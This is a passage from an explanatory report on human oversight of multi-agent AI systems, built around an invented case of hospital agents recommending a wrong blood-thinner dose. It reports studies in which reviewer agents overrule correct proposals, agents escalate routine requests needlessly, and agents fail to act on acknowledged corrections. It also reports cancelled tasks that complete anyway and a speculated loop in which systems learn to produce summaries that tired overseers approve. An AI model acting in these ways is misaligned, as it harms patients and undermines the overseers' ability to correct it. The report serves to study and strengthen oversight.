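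On the English-language questions, unanimity rose from 56–90% of cases before the report to 84–97% after it, depending on the model, while unanimous answers became 2 to 9 percentage points less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Across all their main tests, the score fell from 62–69 to 54–57, so agreement after consultation was almost useless for identifying wrong answers.

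Conferring made unanimity a weaker sign of a correct answer because lone dissenters gave way at similar rates whether they were right or wrong. When one agent disagreed with two, it joined the majority in 59–72% of cases if it had been right and in 63–78% if it had been wrong. As a result, the final unanimity mixed two groups of cases with very different accuracy. The final answer was right 81–94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time when they had begun two against one. A simulation with the recorded votes confirmed that conferring would not have weakened the signal if only mistaken agents had given way.

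The physician would see no difference between the two groups. If the kidney agent had objected to the dose and the reviewer had sent the opinions back for another round, the physician might well have received the same unanimous recommendation without seeing the message that contained the objection.

### What people do with a unanimous panel

The person also has to weigh agreement correctly, and there are reasons to expect that she won't. One is automation bias, the over-reliance that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which erroneous AI suggestions reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians were trained to use AI and could choose not to consult it. When there are several agents, she may also treat overlapping sources as if they were independent and so count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian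 Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this "correlation neglect".

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on panels of AI advisers. Its 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: predicting whether a person described in a census profile earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. For each case, participants recorded a first answer, read the AI advisers' predictions and short reasons, and then gave a final answer. Every adviser was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time.

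In the main study, 260 people had panels of one, three or five advisers. Three advisers led to more accurate decisions than one on income (73.7% against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not on recidivism. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one. The remaining 88 participants had three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features made no difference to participants' accuracy or to how far they followed the advice.

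Whether the advisers agreed mattered much more. The table shows the average share of cases in which people responded as they should have to panels of three.

| Task | Kept a right answer against wrong advice: unanimous panel | The same: split panel | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice: unanimous panel | The same: split panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
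| Recidivism | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Dating | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

On the income task, people who started with the right answer abandoned it about four times in five when all three advisers were wrong. They were also much more willing to accept correct advice when it was unanimous. When a participant's first answer differed from the panel's, final accuracy was slightly higher with unanimous panels on the income task (0.57 against 0.51), with no significant difference on the other tasks. Deference therefore did not make these participants less accurate overall, but it did reduce their accuracy when the panel was unanimously wrong, which is when a human override is needed.

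Tsuchiya and Baba think that participants showed two kinds of conformity. People may follow a group because they think it is probably right or because they dislike standing out. Participants mentioned both reasons in their comments, and a few said they felt pressure from the panel. The first reason is probably more important for the physician because the six agents can't disapprove of her, although her hospital can.

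There are several reasons not to apply these figures directly to a hospital. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that make predictions through a series of yes-or-no splits, and a language model only worded their reasons. The participants were crowd workers making quick judgements outside their own fields, with no responsibility for a patient. Most importantly, Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign unanimity at random. It arose when a case led all three trees to the same answer. A profile that leads three trees to the same wrong answer may also mislead people, and someone who had judged it correctly may have been unsure and easy to sway. Some of the gap between 0.21 and 0.60 could therefore come from the cases rather than the agreement.

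In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that assessed the photographs and the technical details separately, then combined the two assessments. They chose cases so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Showing people that the assessments agreed still made them follow the advice more, whether the advice was right or wrong. Showing them a disagreement did not change their decisions. Two parts of one system are not quite the same as a panel of separate agents, but the result makes it harder to attribute the whole effect of agreement to misleading cases.

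There is also evidence that people can resist bad advice, though less well when it confirms a mistake they have already made. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, which misled them in only 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team missed correct advice 64.5% of the time. A physician who already leans towards the full dose would be in a similar position, with four agents confirming that view.

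### Agents as members of a group

A physician would keep working with the agents beyond 50 cases, and repeated contact may weaken resistance. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reported on 127 people who played a naming game in groups with varying shares of AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, randomly paired players described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were.

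When one in eight players was an agent, the group's final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups, and the agents mostly moved towards the humans' wording. Agreement fell by 23% when agents made up a third of the group and by 15% when they made up half. When three quarters of the players were agents, groups again agreed strongly, but on the agents' wording. Groups led by humans used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while groups led by agents settled on "triangle" and "square". People were at first reluctant to copy partners they took to be AI, but gradually adopted the agents' wording as it became the norm.

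The agents' influence came partly from their similarity to one another. Their descriptions were more alike than the humans' before any communication took place, which resembles the shared starting point behind correlated errors. But the game has no right answer and rewards players for matching their partners, so going along with the agents was a sensible strategy. Unlike Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, the game cannot show people abandoning a correct answer. It does add evidence that reluctance to follow AI may not last.

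Seeing an agent change its position can also influence people. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader, most of them alongside a second AI acting as a fellow listener. People's attitudes changed more when that listener adopted the persuader's view and less when it resisted. The study tested persuasion about habits rather than advice on a factual question. Still, a hospital might hesitate to display a line such as "the kidney agent initially objected but now agrees", since the agent may have changed its position for no good reason.

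### Approval fatigue and loss of skill

Tsuchiya and Baba's sessions lasted about 50 minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) examines what happens to overseers over months and years. It is a position paper based on other people's studies, with no new experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues begin their argument with approval fatigue. Agents keep asking for permission, produce more material than anyone can read and are usually right, so people stop looking closely at what they approve. People also practise the underlying task less and slowly lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. Here the argument draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, which holds that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Finally, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train their systems on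 them, this creates a feedback loop in which the systems may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

The evidence for these steps varies. The short-term biases have experimental support, including the results above. For approval fatigue, the paper relies largely on self-reports and on accounts of software developers who supervise coding agents. This evidence is reason to take the problem seriously, but it does not establish how quickly attention fades or in whom. Mitchell and colleagues base their claims about loss of skill and weaker critical thinking on research into sustained AI use, and they describe brain measurements of people who wrote essays with AI as initial evidence. None of this directly shows what happens to physicians who take advice from a group of agents. The feedback loop is conjecture, and the paper labels it "potential". The paper's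 summary that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore stronger than its evidence.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and answers that following and authorising a sequence of actions is harder than judging a search result. This is a fair answer for a coding agent that asks permission every few minutes, but it is weaker for the physician, who receives one recommendation per case. The greater danger for her seems to be losing some of the knowledge that an effective override requires. After two years of accepting recommended doses, she may no longer remember that the guideline has a weight limit at 60 kg, and then even a recommendation that displayed the patient's weight would not make her suspicious.

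### Own judgement first, visible dissent or fewer advisers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the agents' recommendation. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and records every disagreement. It is clearly not enough, because all of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did this and many still deferred to the agents. (Nobody in the experiment skipped the step, so it can't show whether they would have done worse without it.) In the hospital, the main benefit would be that the physician has to open the record and find a weight to settle on a dose herself, and she would probably find last week's. If she worked only from the agents' packet, she would repeat their mistake. Because she has to do the job twice, a hospital might require this for a sample of cases and for drugs where a wrong dose is dangerous,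 which would also keep her in practice.

The evidence that showing dissent helps is mixed. People who consulted a split panel of three kept their correct answers more often, but they also rejected correct advice more often. In panels of five, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority view on recidivism and dating, but did not significantly help them keep correct answers. Consulting a panel that split three to two did not improve accuracy. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the advice's reliability.

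Dissent can also be too common to be a useful warning. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, at least two will oppose the rest in about 61% of cases, even though the majority is almost always right. The agents' final positions are also the wrong measure of dissent. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the votes from before the agents confer and sending cases where those votes were split to a clinician. This requires almost no extra computation because the system has already produced the votes. When they let agents confer only after an initial split, accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the full procedure's, and the number of model calls per question fell from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

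None of this would have helped the 82-year-old patient, because all the agents had read the old weight and there was no dissent to show. For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose a system that searches for evidence against a unanimous answer and then asks the model again. In their trials, wrong answers changed 14–26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3–5.5% of the time. The difference is useful, but most of the wrong answers did not change. In the hospital, a challenge would work only if the system went back to the patient's record and found the newer weight.

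Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did not benefit significantly from having more than three advisers, and in Kohli's panel of nine models, the first five supplied 90% of the independent information. If a hospital runs several agents merely to collect more votes on the same question, it can drop most of them with little loss. The hospital can keep the heart, kidney and medication agents, because each is supposed to notice something the others would miss, and change what it tells the physician. Instead of "Four agents agree," which could lead her to count four opinions, it can report "All four relied on one weight, 66 kg, recorded two years ago," so that she knows they had one source and where to look.

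## How an override takes effect across all the agents

Suppose the hospital's recommendation now lists its only source, a weight of 66 kg recorded two years ago. The physician opens the record, finds a weight of 58 kg from last week and prescribes half the dose. The prescription is right, but the six agents' working memory still holds the old weight and three opinions in favour of the full dose.

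In the invented case, the coordinator started two more tasks while the physician was reading, to save time. The medication agent is writing a leaflet that tells the patient how many tablets to take, and the kidney agent is choosing dates for blood tests. The coordinator has also sent its recommendation to the program that drafts letters to family doctors. If only the prescription changes, the patient may go home with the right tablets but a leaflet for twice the dose, and her family doctor may receive a letter recommending the full dose.

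### One override, from the screen to the last copy

The override has to reach every place where the rejected advice, or the mistake behind it, is still in use.

| Step | What the system does | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Record the override | It stores the new dose, the corrected weight, and the patient and drug they apply to. | The agents have only a click on "reject" to go on. |
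| Halt dependent tasks | It stops the leaflet but lets the blood-test schedule continue. | The patient reads the wrong dose at home. |
| Withdraw messages | It removes the old packet and opinions from the agents' working memory and sends a correction to the letter program. | The family doctor continues the full dose. |
| Correct memory | It marks the old weight as out of date and corrects whatever the agents concluded from it. | An agent retrieves "full dose appropriate" at her next admission. |
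| Block a reissue | It compares new advice with the override before anyone sees it. | The next morning, the coordinator recommends "standard dosing" to a colleague. |

The record needs both of the physician's corrections, the one to the dose and the one to the weight. If it contains only the new dose, the agents will still use 66 kg when somebody asks about another drug. With only the new weight, the coordinator may well work out the right dose, but the record won't show that the physician has already decided it.

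People usually correct agents by typing a sentence into the conversation. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this can fail. The model has to guess what a remark like "too high, use the lower one" applies to and for how long, and the remark loses influence as later messages accumulate. The paper proposes a form with fixed fields instead. Software rejects incomplete forms before any agent sees them and places valid ones at the top of what the coordinator reads.

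The coordinator has to record each task's inputs when it assigns the task, so that the system can identify and halt the tasks that relied on the old weight. Without those records, the hospital can only guess which tasks to halt or stop them all, including the blood-test schedule, which is still valid. The system also has to halt the affected tasks before it corrects the memory, because a task that is still running could write the old weight back.

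Withdrawing a message is difficult because a model that has received it uses it along with everything else it was given. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a receiving agent enough evidence to answer a question and varied only the message it got from another agent. Across five sets of tasks and five receiving models, the message displaced 297 of the 2,667 answers that the receiver had got right on its own (11.1%), and 32% in the worst combination. In 77 of the 82 cases they examined closely, the receiver had adopted the exact wrong answer in the message. Telling the receiver to put the evidence first did not help.

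Forwarding last week's weight with a note to prefer it would therefore be a weak remedy. When Gong and colleagues removed wrong messages and had the receiver answer again, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the task. Switching to a different receiving model added another 10.9 to 24.1 points. If the wrong message stayed, naming its exact error helped more than a general warning. These experiments relied on knowing which messages were wrong. That information is seldom available to an automatic system, but in the hospital the physician has just supplied it. Removing correct messages lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, so the system should withdraw only what depends on the 66 kg figure. It could then restart the three specialists with a new packet and without their old opinions.

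Correcting memory does not mean deleting the number. The patient did weigh 66 kg two years ago, and a doctor who wants to know why she has lost weight will need that figure. The system should mark it as out of date and correct the statements that agents derived from it, such as a saved summary that she qualifies for the full dose. Because the recommendation also went into the patient record, a correction confined to the agents' own memory would leave a copy for the next search to find. (How long the system should keep such memories at all is a matter for a later section.)

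Memory updates can fail for mundane reasons. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes software that could not save to external memory because adding the agents' roles to a collection's name made the name too long. After a correction to the patient's weight, the hospital could have the retrieval agent look it up and check which value comes back.

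The last step is to stop the coordinator from repeating the rejected advice in other words. The check has to compare the meaning of the advice, in this case a patient, a drug and a daily dose, with the override record, because a filter that looks for the rejected sentence would miss "no dose reduction needed". In the design by Tran and colleagues, the coordinator can read override records but cannot create, edit or delete them.

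But their results varied widely between models. They tested nine models as coordinators of simulated robots in eight scenarios. In one scenario, an urgent task appeared partway through and a robot had to change course. With the structured record, five models improved from a success rate of about 80% to 100%, but one fell from 80% to zero and another to 17%. The comparison group received no correction, so the experiment cannot show that a structured record works better than the same correction in plain words. A hospital would have to test the mechanism on its own model and keep a check outside the model that compares each new recommendation with the record.

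A block should also end at the right time. Tran and colleagues let some instructions lapse when the job is complete. In the hospital, that would be too early if closing the case counted as completing the job, because the wrong advice could return with the next prescription. A permanent block is dangerous too. If the patient regains weight to 63 kg by September, the guideline calls for the full dose again, and the override that was right in March would then cause an error. The coordinator should be able to reopen the question, provided it tells the physician what has changed since her decision.

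### A safe place to stop

After an override, the system must be able to wait safely for the corrected advice. Switching the agents off is not quite enough. The system should also remove the withdrawn recommendation from every screen or mark it clearly, and prevent any task from sending or storing anything based on it. The physician must still be able to open the record and the guideline without the agents. The case also needs a visible label such as "no valid advice", since a night doctor who finds a blank screen may assume that the last recommendation stands. The patient's treatment stays as it is until a person changes it.

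*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends saving checkpoints during long tasks, so that the agents can return to the last known good state. In the hospital, a checkpoint just before the final recommendation would already contain the wrong weight, which entered at step 3, so the agents have to go back to the point before retrieval. Even then, a rollback restores only the agents. The patient still has the leaflet, so somebody has to phone her.

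### Powers over a single agent

The physician may want to intervene in one part of a case and leave the rest alone. Melih, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence*, describe a system that divides tasks among people and agents, and give people four powers over its assignments:

- *Reject:* the physician declines a task that the system has assigned to her. (The word refers to the task here and not to a piece of advice.)
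- *Delegate:* she gives a task to an agent of her choice, for example by asking the kidney agent to examine the latest blood results.
- *Seize:* she takes over a task from an agent and works out the dose herself.
- *Reassign:* she moves a task from one agent to another, or from an agent to the hospital pharmacist.

The scheme has been tested only with six participants in a simulated emergency, so it is more useful as a list of options than as evidence that they work. In the invented case, seizing the task or reassigning it to a pharmacist who opens the full record would correct the dose. Moving the task from the medication agent to the heart agent would not help, because both agents have the same packet.

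Some corrections require an agent to change course mid-task, which has been difficult for models. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted single agents during tasks on websites. The user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, usually about 60% of the way through. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, met the user's final goal in about 55% of the 165 tasks with an added requirement. The comparison runs never received the change, so some failures may reflect hard tasks rather than poor adaptation. The models also date from late 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. Still, a hospital should not assume that an agent will act on a correction just because it acknowledged it.

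### What a cancel button does

The effect of the physician pressing "stop" depends partly on the protocols that connect the agents to their tools and to one another. A common one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools and data. Under its rules for single requests, the program that receives a cancellation may ignore it if the work is finished or cannot be cancelled. If the cancellation arrives after the answer has been sent, the program that made the request should disregard the answer.

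*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) describes an addition to MCP for longer jobs in which cancellation is "cooperative". The server, the program that does the work, must acknowledge a cancellation request but decides whether and when to stop. A task can therefore end as "completed" after somebody has cancelled it, and the program that sent the request is not required to check. Agno's *Cancel Team Task*, documentation for a framework for building teams of agents, similarly warns that the status "canceled" acknowledges the intention to cancel but does not prove that an active worker has stopped. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the Agent2Agent protocol through which agents exchange tasks, also includes an operation that cancels a task in progress.

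Unlike a cancelled task, a paused task can resume. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* classes a task that is waiting for a user's input as "interrupted", and a cancelled, completed or failed task as finished for good. In the MCP extension, the server pauses a task when it needs input. The extension has methods to check a task, supply the requested input and cancel the task, but none that lets a person pause it. The server should also ignore input it has not requested. If the hospital's system relied on this extension alone, the physician could not add the new weight to the half-written leaflet. She would have to cancel the task and start another, unless the developer had built in a point where the medication agent asks for confirmation.

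The extension also offers no way to list all running tasks. Chang and McCaffrey explain that servers often cannot determine which tasks belong to which user, so a list could expose one user's tasks to another. Omitting the list protects patients' privacy but makes it harder to stop every task. The coordinator has to keep every task's identifier, and if it loses one, the physician may have no way to cancel that task.

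These rules are reasonable because an abrupt stop can leave a record half written. But the protocols leave it optional to keep checking until each task has ended and to discard results that arrive late, so the hospital's software has to do both. Until every task has ended, the screen should show "stop requested", not "stopped".

### When one agent may overrule another

Once the specialists have written new opinions using the correct weight, the reviewer agent checks them. If the reviewer still prefers the full dose, the designer must already have decided whether the reviewer's view is binding or only advice. Ali (2026) tested two answers to this question in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, using language models as the reviewers.

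In each task, a proposal named one of seven options. The best option was the one with the greatest overall benefit among those that satisfied a protected constraint, such as a budget limit. A reviewer model then assessed the proposal. Under broad authority, any readable recommendation from the reviewer became the final decision. Under what Ali calls an evidence gate, the reviewer could replace a proposal only by supplying a record showing that the proposal broke the constraint and that the replacement satisfied it. Ordinary software checked the record against the data.

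The reviewers were two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. In each task set, each model reviewed 96 correct proposals, 96 that broke the constraint, and 96 that obeyed it but were not the best choice. The table shows how broad authority affected the correct and the merely acceptable proposals.

| Task set and reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled | Acceptable proposals improved to the best option |
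|---|---|---|
| Policy choices, Qwen | 85 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| Policy choices, Mistral | 85 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| Public projects, Qwen | 57 of 96 | 49 of 96 |
| Public projects, Mistral | 39 of 96 | 84 of 96 |

The evidence gate prevented all the damage in the middle column and hardly affected the repair of proposals that broke the constraint. Because the gate allows a change only when there is proof of a violation, it also blocked every improvement in the right-hand column, which amounts to 51.0% and 87.5% of the acceptable proposals in the second task set.

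The better rule depends on how often the first agent is right. Among proposals that obey the constraint, the gate gives more correct decisions if the share of correct proposals exceeds i / (s + i). Here s is the rate at which the reviewer spoils correct proposals, and i is the rate at which it improves acceptable ones. On public projects, this threshold is 49 / (57 + 49), or about 46%, for Qwen and 68% for Mistral. On policy choices, the thresholds are only 2.3% and 6.6%.

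Using 48 policy tasks, Ali also gave the reviewers an explicit choice to keep, replace or escalate a proposal. Qwen now kept all 48 correct proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced every correct proposal, and neither model escalated any case. Giving small models like these an "escalate" option therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will hear about a doubtful case. The tasks were also more clear-cut than medical decisions, with seven options in a table and one indisputable best answer.

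The paper suggests, but does not test, a mixed rule in which a reviewer may act alone on violations that software can verify and must send matters of judgement to a person or another process. This would suit the hospital, provided the reviewer could show the physician its objection but not reverse her decision. A gate is reliable only if its data is correct. If the memory correction had failed, the reviewer could have produced a valid-looking certificate that the physician's half dose breaks the guideline.

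### Complying, refusing or escalating

Agents should normally comply with the physician's override, but if she types 50 mg when she means 5, an agent that asks her to confirm is more useful than one that obeys.

In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tested how well language models choose between complying with a request, refusing it and escalating it to a higher authority or human review. They drew 600 situations from public records such as air accident investigations, and worded each request in four ways: neutrally, urgently, with an appeal to authority, and with pressure to conform. They tested eight models in three arrangements. In the first, a single agent decided alone. In the second, one specialist considered policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight before a final agent decided. In the third, three specialists each considered one of these questions, and the final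 agent combined their views.

| Arrangement | Average accuracy | Cases escalated when the right answer was to comply or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.13% | 3.79% |
| One specialist, then a final agent | 59.93% | 15.75% |
| Three specialists, then a final agent | 55.48% | 28.27% |

Part of the increase in needless escalation seems to come from making the three questions explicit, and the rest from splitting them among specialists. When one specialist disagreed with the other two, Mistral-Small, as the final agent, followed the lone specialist in 69.8% of cases if it voted to escalate but in only 0.2% if it voted to comply. The bias varied by model, and Llama-3.2-3B mostly followed lone votes to comply.

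All three specialists had the job of looking for problems, so a different team might escalate less. Most of the models were small, and even the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is well behind current systems. The result is still a useful warning for designers, because if more than a quarter of routine corrections came back to the physician as questions, she would soon approve them without reading or stop making corrections. An agent that never escalates would leave her typing error in place. A hospital could reduce both problems by using fixed rules in ordinary software to trigger escalation, for example whenever a dose exceeds the guideline's maximum, instead of leaving the choice to the agents.

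### Should the physician have to give reasons?

Ali's result shows how often two small models spoil correct proposals. Physicians may do so far less often, or for different reasons, so the result is not enough to show that people, too, should have to prove their case before they overrule the agents, and the case for stated reasons needs other support.

If the doctor gives a reason for an override, the system can identify what to repair. The feedback form that Melih and colleagues propose has labels such as "outdated data", "logical flaw" and "lacks context", plus a space for the correction. In the hospital, "outdated data" would mean replacing the packet, while "logical flaw" would mean keeping the packet and rerunning one specialist. This is consistent with Gong and colleagues' finding that an exact description of the error works better than a general warning. Reasons also help the next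 doctor on duty and make it easier to find false overrides afterwards.

But writing reasons takes time, and the hospital already expects the physician to finish each case in four minutes. Sterz and colleagues worry that people will override less if they expect trouble explaining themselves, and that concern fully applies here. Some good reasons are also hard to put into a form. A physician may halve a dose because the patient seemed unsteady on her feet, which no guideline lists as a condition. If the software accepted only checkable grounds, it would block the physician much as the evidence gate blocked useful improvements.

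It is probably better to let the override take effect at once and ask for the reason afterwards, from a short list that includes "clinical judgement". MCP similarly treats the reason for a cancellation as an optional note. The hospital can reasonably demand more when an override adds risk, for instance when it raises a dose above the guideline's maximum. The section on logs discusses what the override record should contain and how long the hospital should keep it.

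If physicians must give a reason only when they disagree with the agents, agreeing becomes the easy way to finish a case. On Melih and colleagues' form, physicians must label every decision, including acceptance, which removes this imbalance. The objection is that a physician who accepts 98 of 100 recommendations would have to justify all 98, and would soon click "follows guideline" without thinking. She could also copy the agents' explanation, which would not show her own judgement.

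Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, propose a way to ask people for less input. Their method selects the parts of a case where a human view would add most to the AI's assessment. In a test on 3,408 conference papers, predictions of a paper's score that used human views on three of ten aspects came close to those that used all ten. However, the human views came from old reviews, and no reviewer used the method live. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they want the human judgement to come first. They also recommend listing the factors that no person has checked and reserving some factors for human review in every case. For a blood thinner, the hospital could reserve the patient's weight. The physician would enter only the current weight and its date, instead of working out a whole dose beforehand, and the software would compare the entry with the agents' figure. This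 would take far less time than writing a justification.

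## How to test whether people can overrule the system

Even if the hospital shows the patient's weight and its date, gives overrides immediate effect and halts dependent tasks, it still needs to test whether a physician with a full waiting room would catch the wrong dose. The possible tests differ greatly in cost and in how much they can prove.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of options, from a checklist to an experiment. For the checklist, an auditor turns Article 14 of the AI Act into items to tick, such as whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In the experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while testers record whether the overseers notice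 wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

A checklist is cheap and resembles what auditors already do with other software. But a hospital can satisfy every item even if its physicians never catch an error. Adding items does not solve this, and Langer and colleagues point out that the list has no natural end, since an auditor could also ask about the overseers' skills or the length of their shifts, in any amount of detail. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards.

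An experiment measures what the hospital wants to know, but it needs people experienced in user studies, and its results may not apply elsewhere. A physician who catches dosing errors may still miss a wrongly staged cancer. An experiment also needs a right answer to compare decisions with. The dosing guideline provides one, but there is no agreed answer on whether a decision about housing benefit was fair.

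Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. That rule would fail in the invented hospital because the checklist result would be clear. The physicians have been trained, the stop button exists, and a human writes every prescription. It seems better to base the decision on the possible harm. The hospital should first use a checklist to rule out set-ups where physicians can't overrule the system, such as one whose "reject" button does nothing. It should then run an experiment wherever a missed error could injure someone.

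In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) expects organisations to log when reviewers challenge or override an automated decision, and suggests testing the review process on a sample of decisions. It also lists "mystery shopping", in which testers supply deliberately misleading information, but only as an option to consider. For a system that recommends drug doses, mystery shopping is the exercise most likely to uncover a problem.

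### Why the override rate reveals little

The override rate, the share of recommendations that a person rejects or changes, is the easiest figure to take from a log. Suppose two physicians, Dr Ames and Dr Boyle, work through the same 200 cases. Testers have placed a known mistake, called a seeded error, in the advice for 40 of the cases, and the advice for the other 160 is right.

| | Dr Ames | Dr Boyle |
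|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 28 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 16 of 160 | 35 of 160 |
| Override rate | 22% | 22% |
| Hit rate | 70% | 22.5% |
| False override rate | 10% | 21.9% |
| d′ | about 1.8 | about 0 |

The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a physician rejects, and the false override rate is the share of right ones that she rejects. Both physicians override 44 recommendations, but Dr Boyle rejects right and wrong ones at about the same rate. She would do about as well by rejecting 22% of the recommendations at random. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would miss this and consider the two physicians equally vigilant.

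The last row comes from signal detection theory, a way of separating how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to say "yes". Two of the authors of the checklist paper, Langer and Baum, had already applied it to the oversight of AI in 2024. The theory assumes that each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the physician, and that she rejects it if her suspicion passes some threshold. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

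d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The result is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8, for Dr Ames and −0.76 − (−0.78), or about 0.02, for Dr Boyle.

A low override rate can also hide good judgement. A third physician, Dr Cole, rejects 20 of the wrong recommendations and six of the right ones. Her override rate is only 13%, but her d′ is again about 1.8. She can tell good advice from bad as well as Dr Ames can, but wants stronger grounds before she rejects anything. Whether the hospital should prefer Dr Ames or Dr Cole depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Too much blood thinner can cause a bleed, and too little leaves the patient at risk of a stroke. Telling physicians to reject advice whenever they are in doubt would make Dr Cole more like Dr Ames, but it would not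 help Dr Boyle, who needs better information or more training.

The measure assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and its formula gives no finite value if a physician catches every error or never makes a false override. A hospital should therefore report both rates next to d′.

The results should also include the uncertainty in each hit rate. Dr Ames caught 28 of 40 seeded errors, so the 95% interval for her hit rate runs from about 55% to 82%. The test shows that she catches a larger share of errors than Dr Boyle, whose interval is roughly 12% to 38%, but it can't show whether her true rate is 60% or 80%. Testers would need about 320 seeded errors to estimate a hit rate of 70% to within five percentage points.

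Real errors are probably much rarer than one in five. If the agents are wrong in 2% of cases, 1,000 cases contain 20 errors. At her measured rates, Dr Ames would catch 14 of them but also reject 98 correct recommendations, so seven out of eight of her overrides would be mistakes. Gaube and colleagues note that human oversight can itself introduce errors. In practice, Dr Ames would probably become more reluctant to reject advice that is nearly always right, and would then catch a smaller share of the errors. Rates measured in a test with many errors are therefore not a reliable forecast of daily work.

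### Designing a test with seeded errors

A test should match the usual working conditions, including the workload. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. In the invented hospital, physicians should have their usual four minutes per case, on their usual screen and with the usual interruptions. A test in a quiet room with no time limit would show whether they know the guideline, but not whether they have a chance to apply it.

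The physicians should know about the hospital's tests and agree to them, but they should not know which cases contain an error, because they would surely look harder if someone had just told them there was a mistake to find. A small experiment on an AI model illustrates this. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave ChatGPT chemistry results containing five planted deviations and asked it to evaluate them. It noticed three, and found the other two only after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. The pilot had six conversations and no human reviewers, so it is only suggestive.

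Lavinda's method of building cases is more useful to the hospital than her results. She pairs each flawed case with a sound version that differs in only one fact. The hospital's flawed case could be the 82-year-old with the outdated weight. In the sound version, she still weighed 66 kg last week, so the full dose is right. A physician who halves the dose for every frail patient will catch the error in the flawed case but make a false override in the sound one. Testers should give each physician only one version, because anyone who saw both would notice the pattern. They should also have a pharmacist check every pair, because some of Lavinda's flawed cases differed from the original in more than the intended fact.

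Testers also need to record what the physician does after she rejects the advice. In one of Lavinda's cases, the model's output identified a wrong unit but carried a false conclusion into the corrected calculation. A physician could similarly reject the full dose and prescribe another wrong one. Testers should count this as noticing the error but not correcting it.

People are more likely to follow agents that agree with each other, so the test needs both unanimous and divided panels. It also needs errors that start with one agent and errors that all the agents share. The table gives an invented example of each combination. In the top row, the patient is over 80 and has poor kidney function, so the half dose is right.

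| | Unanimous panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| The error starts with one agent | The kidney agent misreads a blood test as normal. The others adopt its view when they confer, and all recommend the full dose. | The kidney agent misreads the test and the others object, but the coordinator follows the kidney agent. |
| All agents share the error | All read the old weight and recommend the full dose. | All read the old weight, but the medication agent objects to the drug because of another medicine the patient takes. |

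The bottom right case may be the worst. After the physician notices, investigates and settles a disagreement between the agents, she may feel that she has checked the case. But the disagreement was about something else, and nobody has checked the weight.

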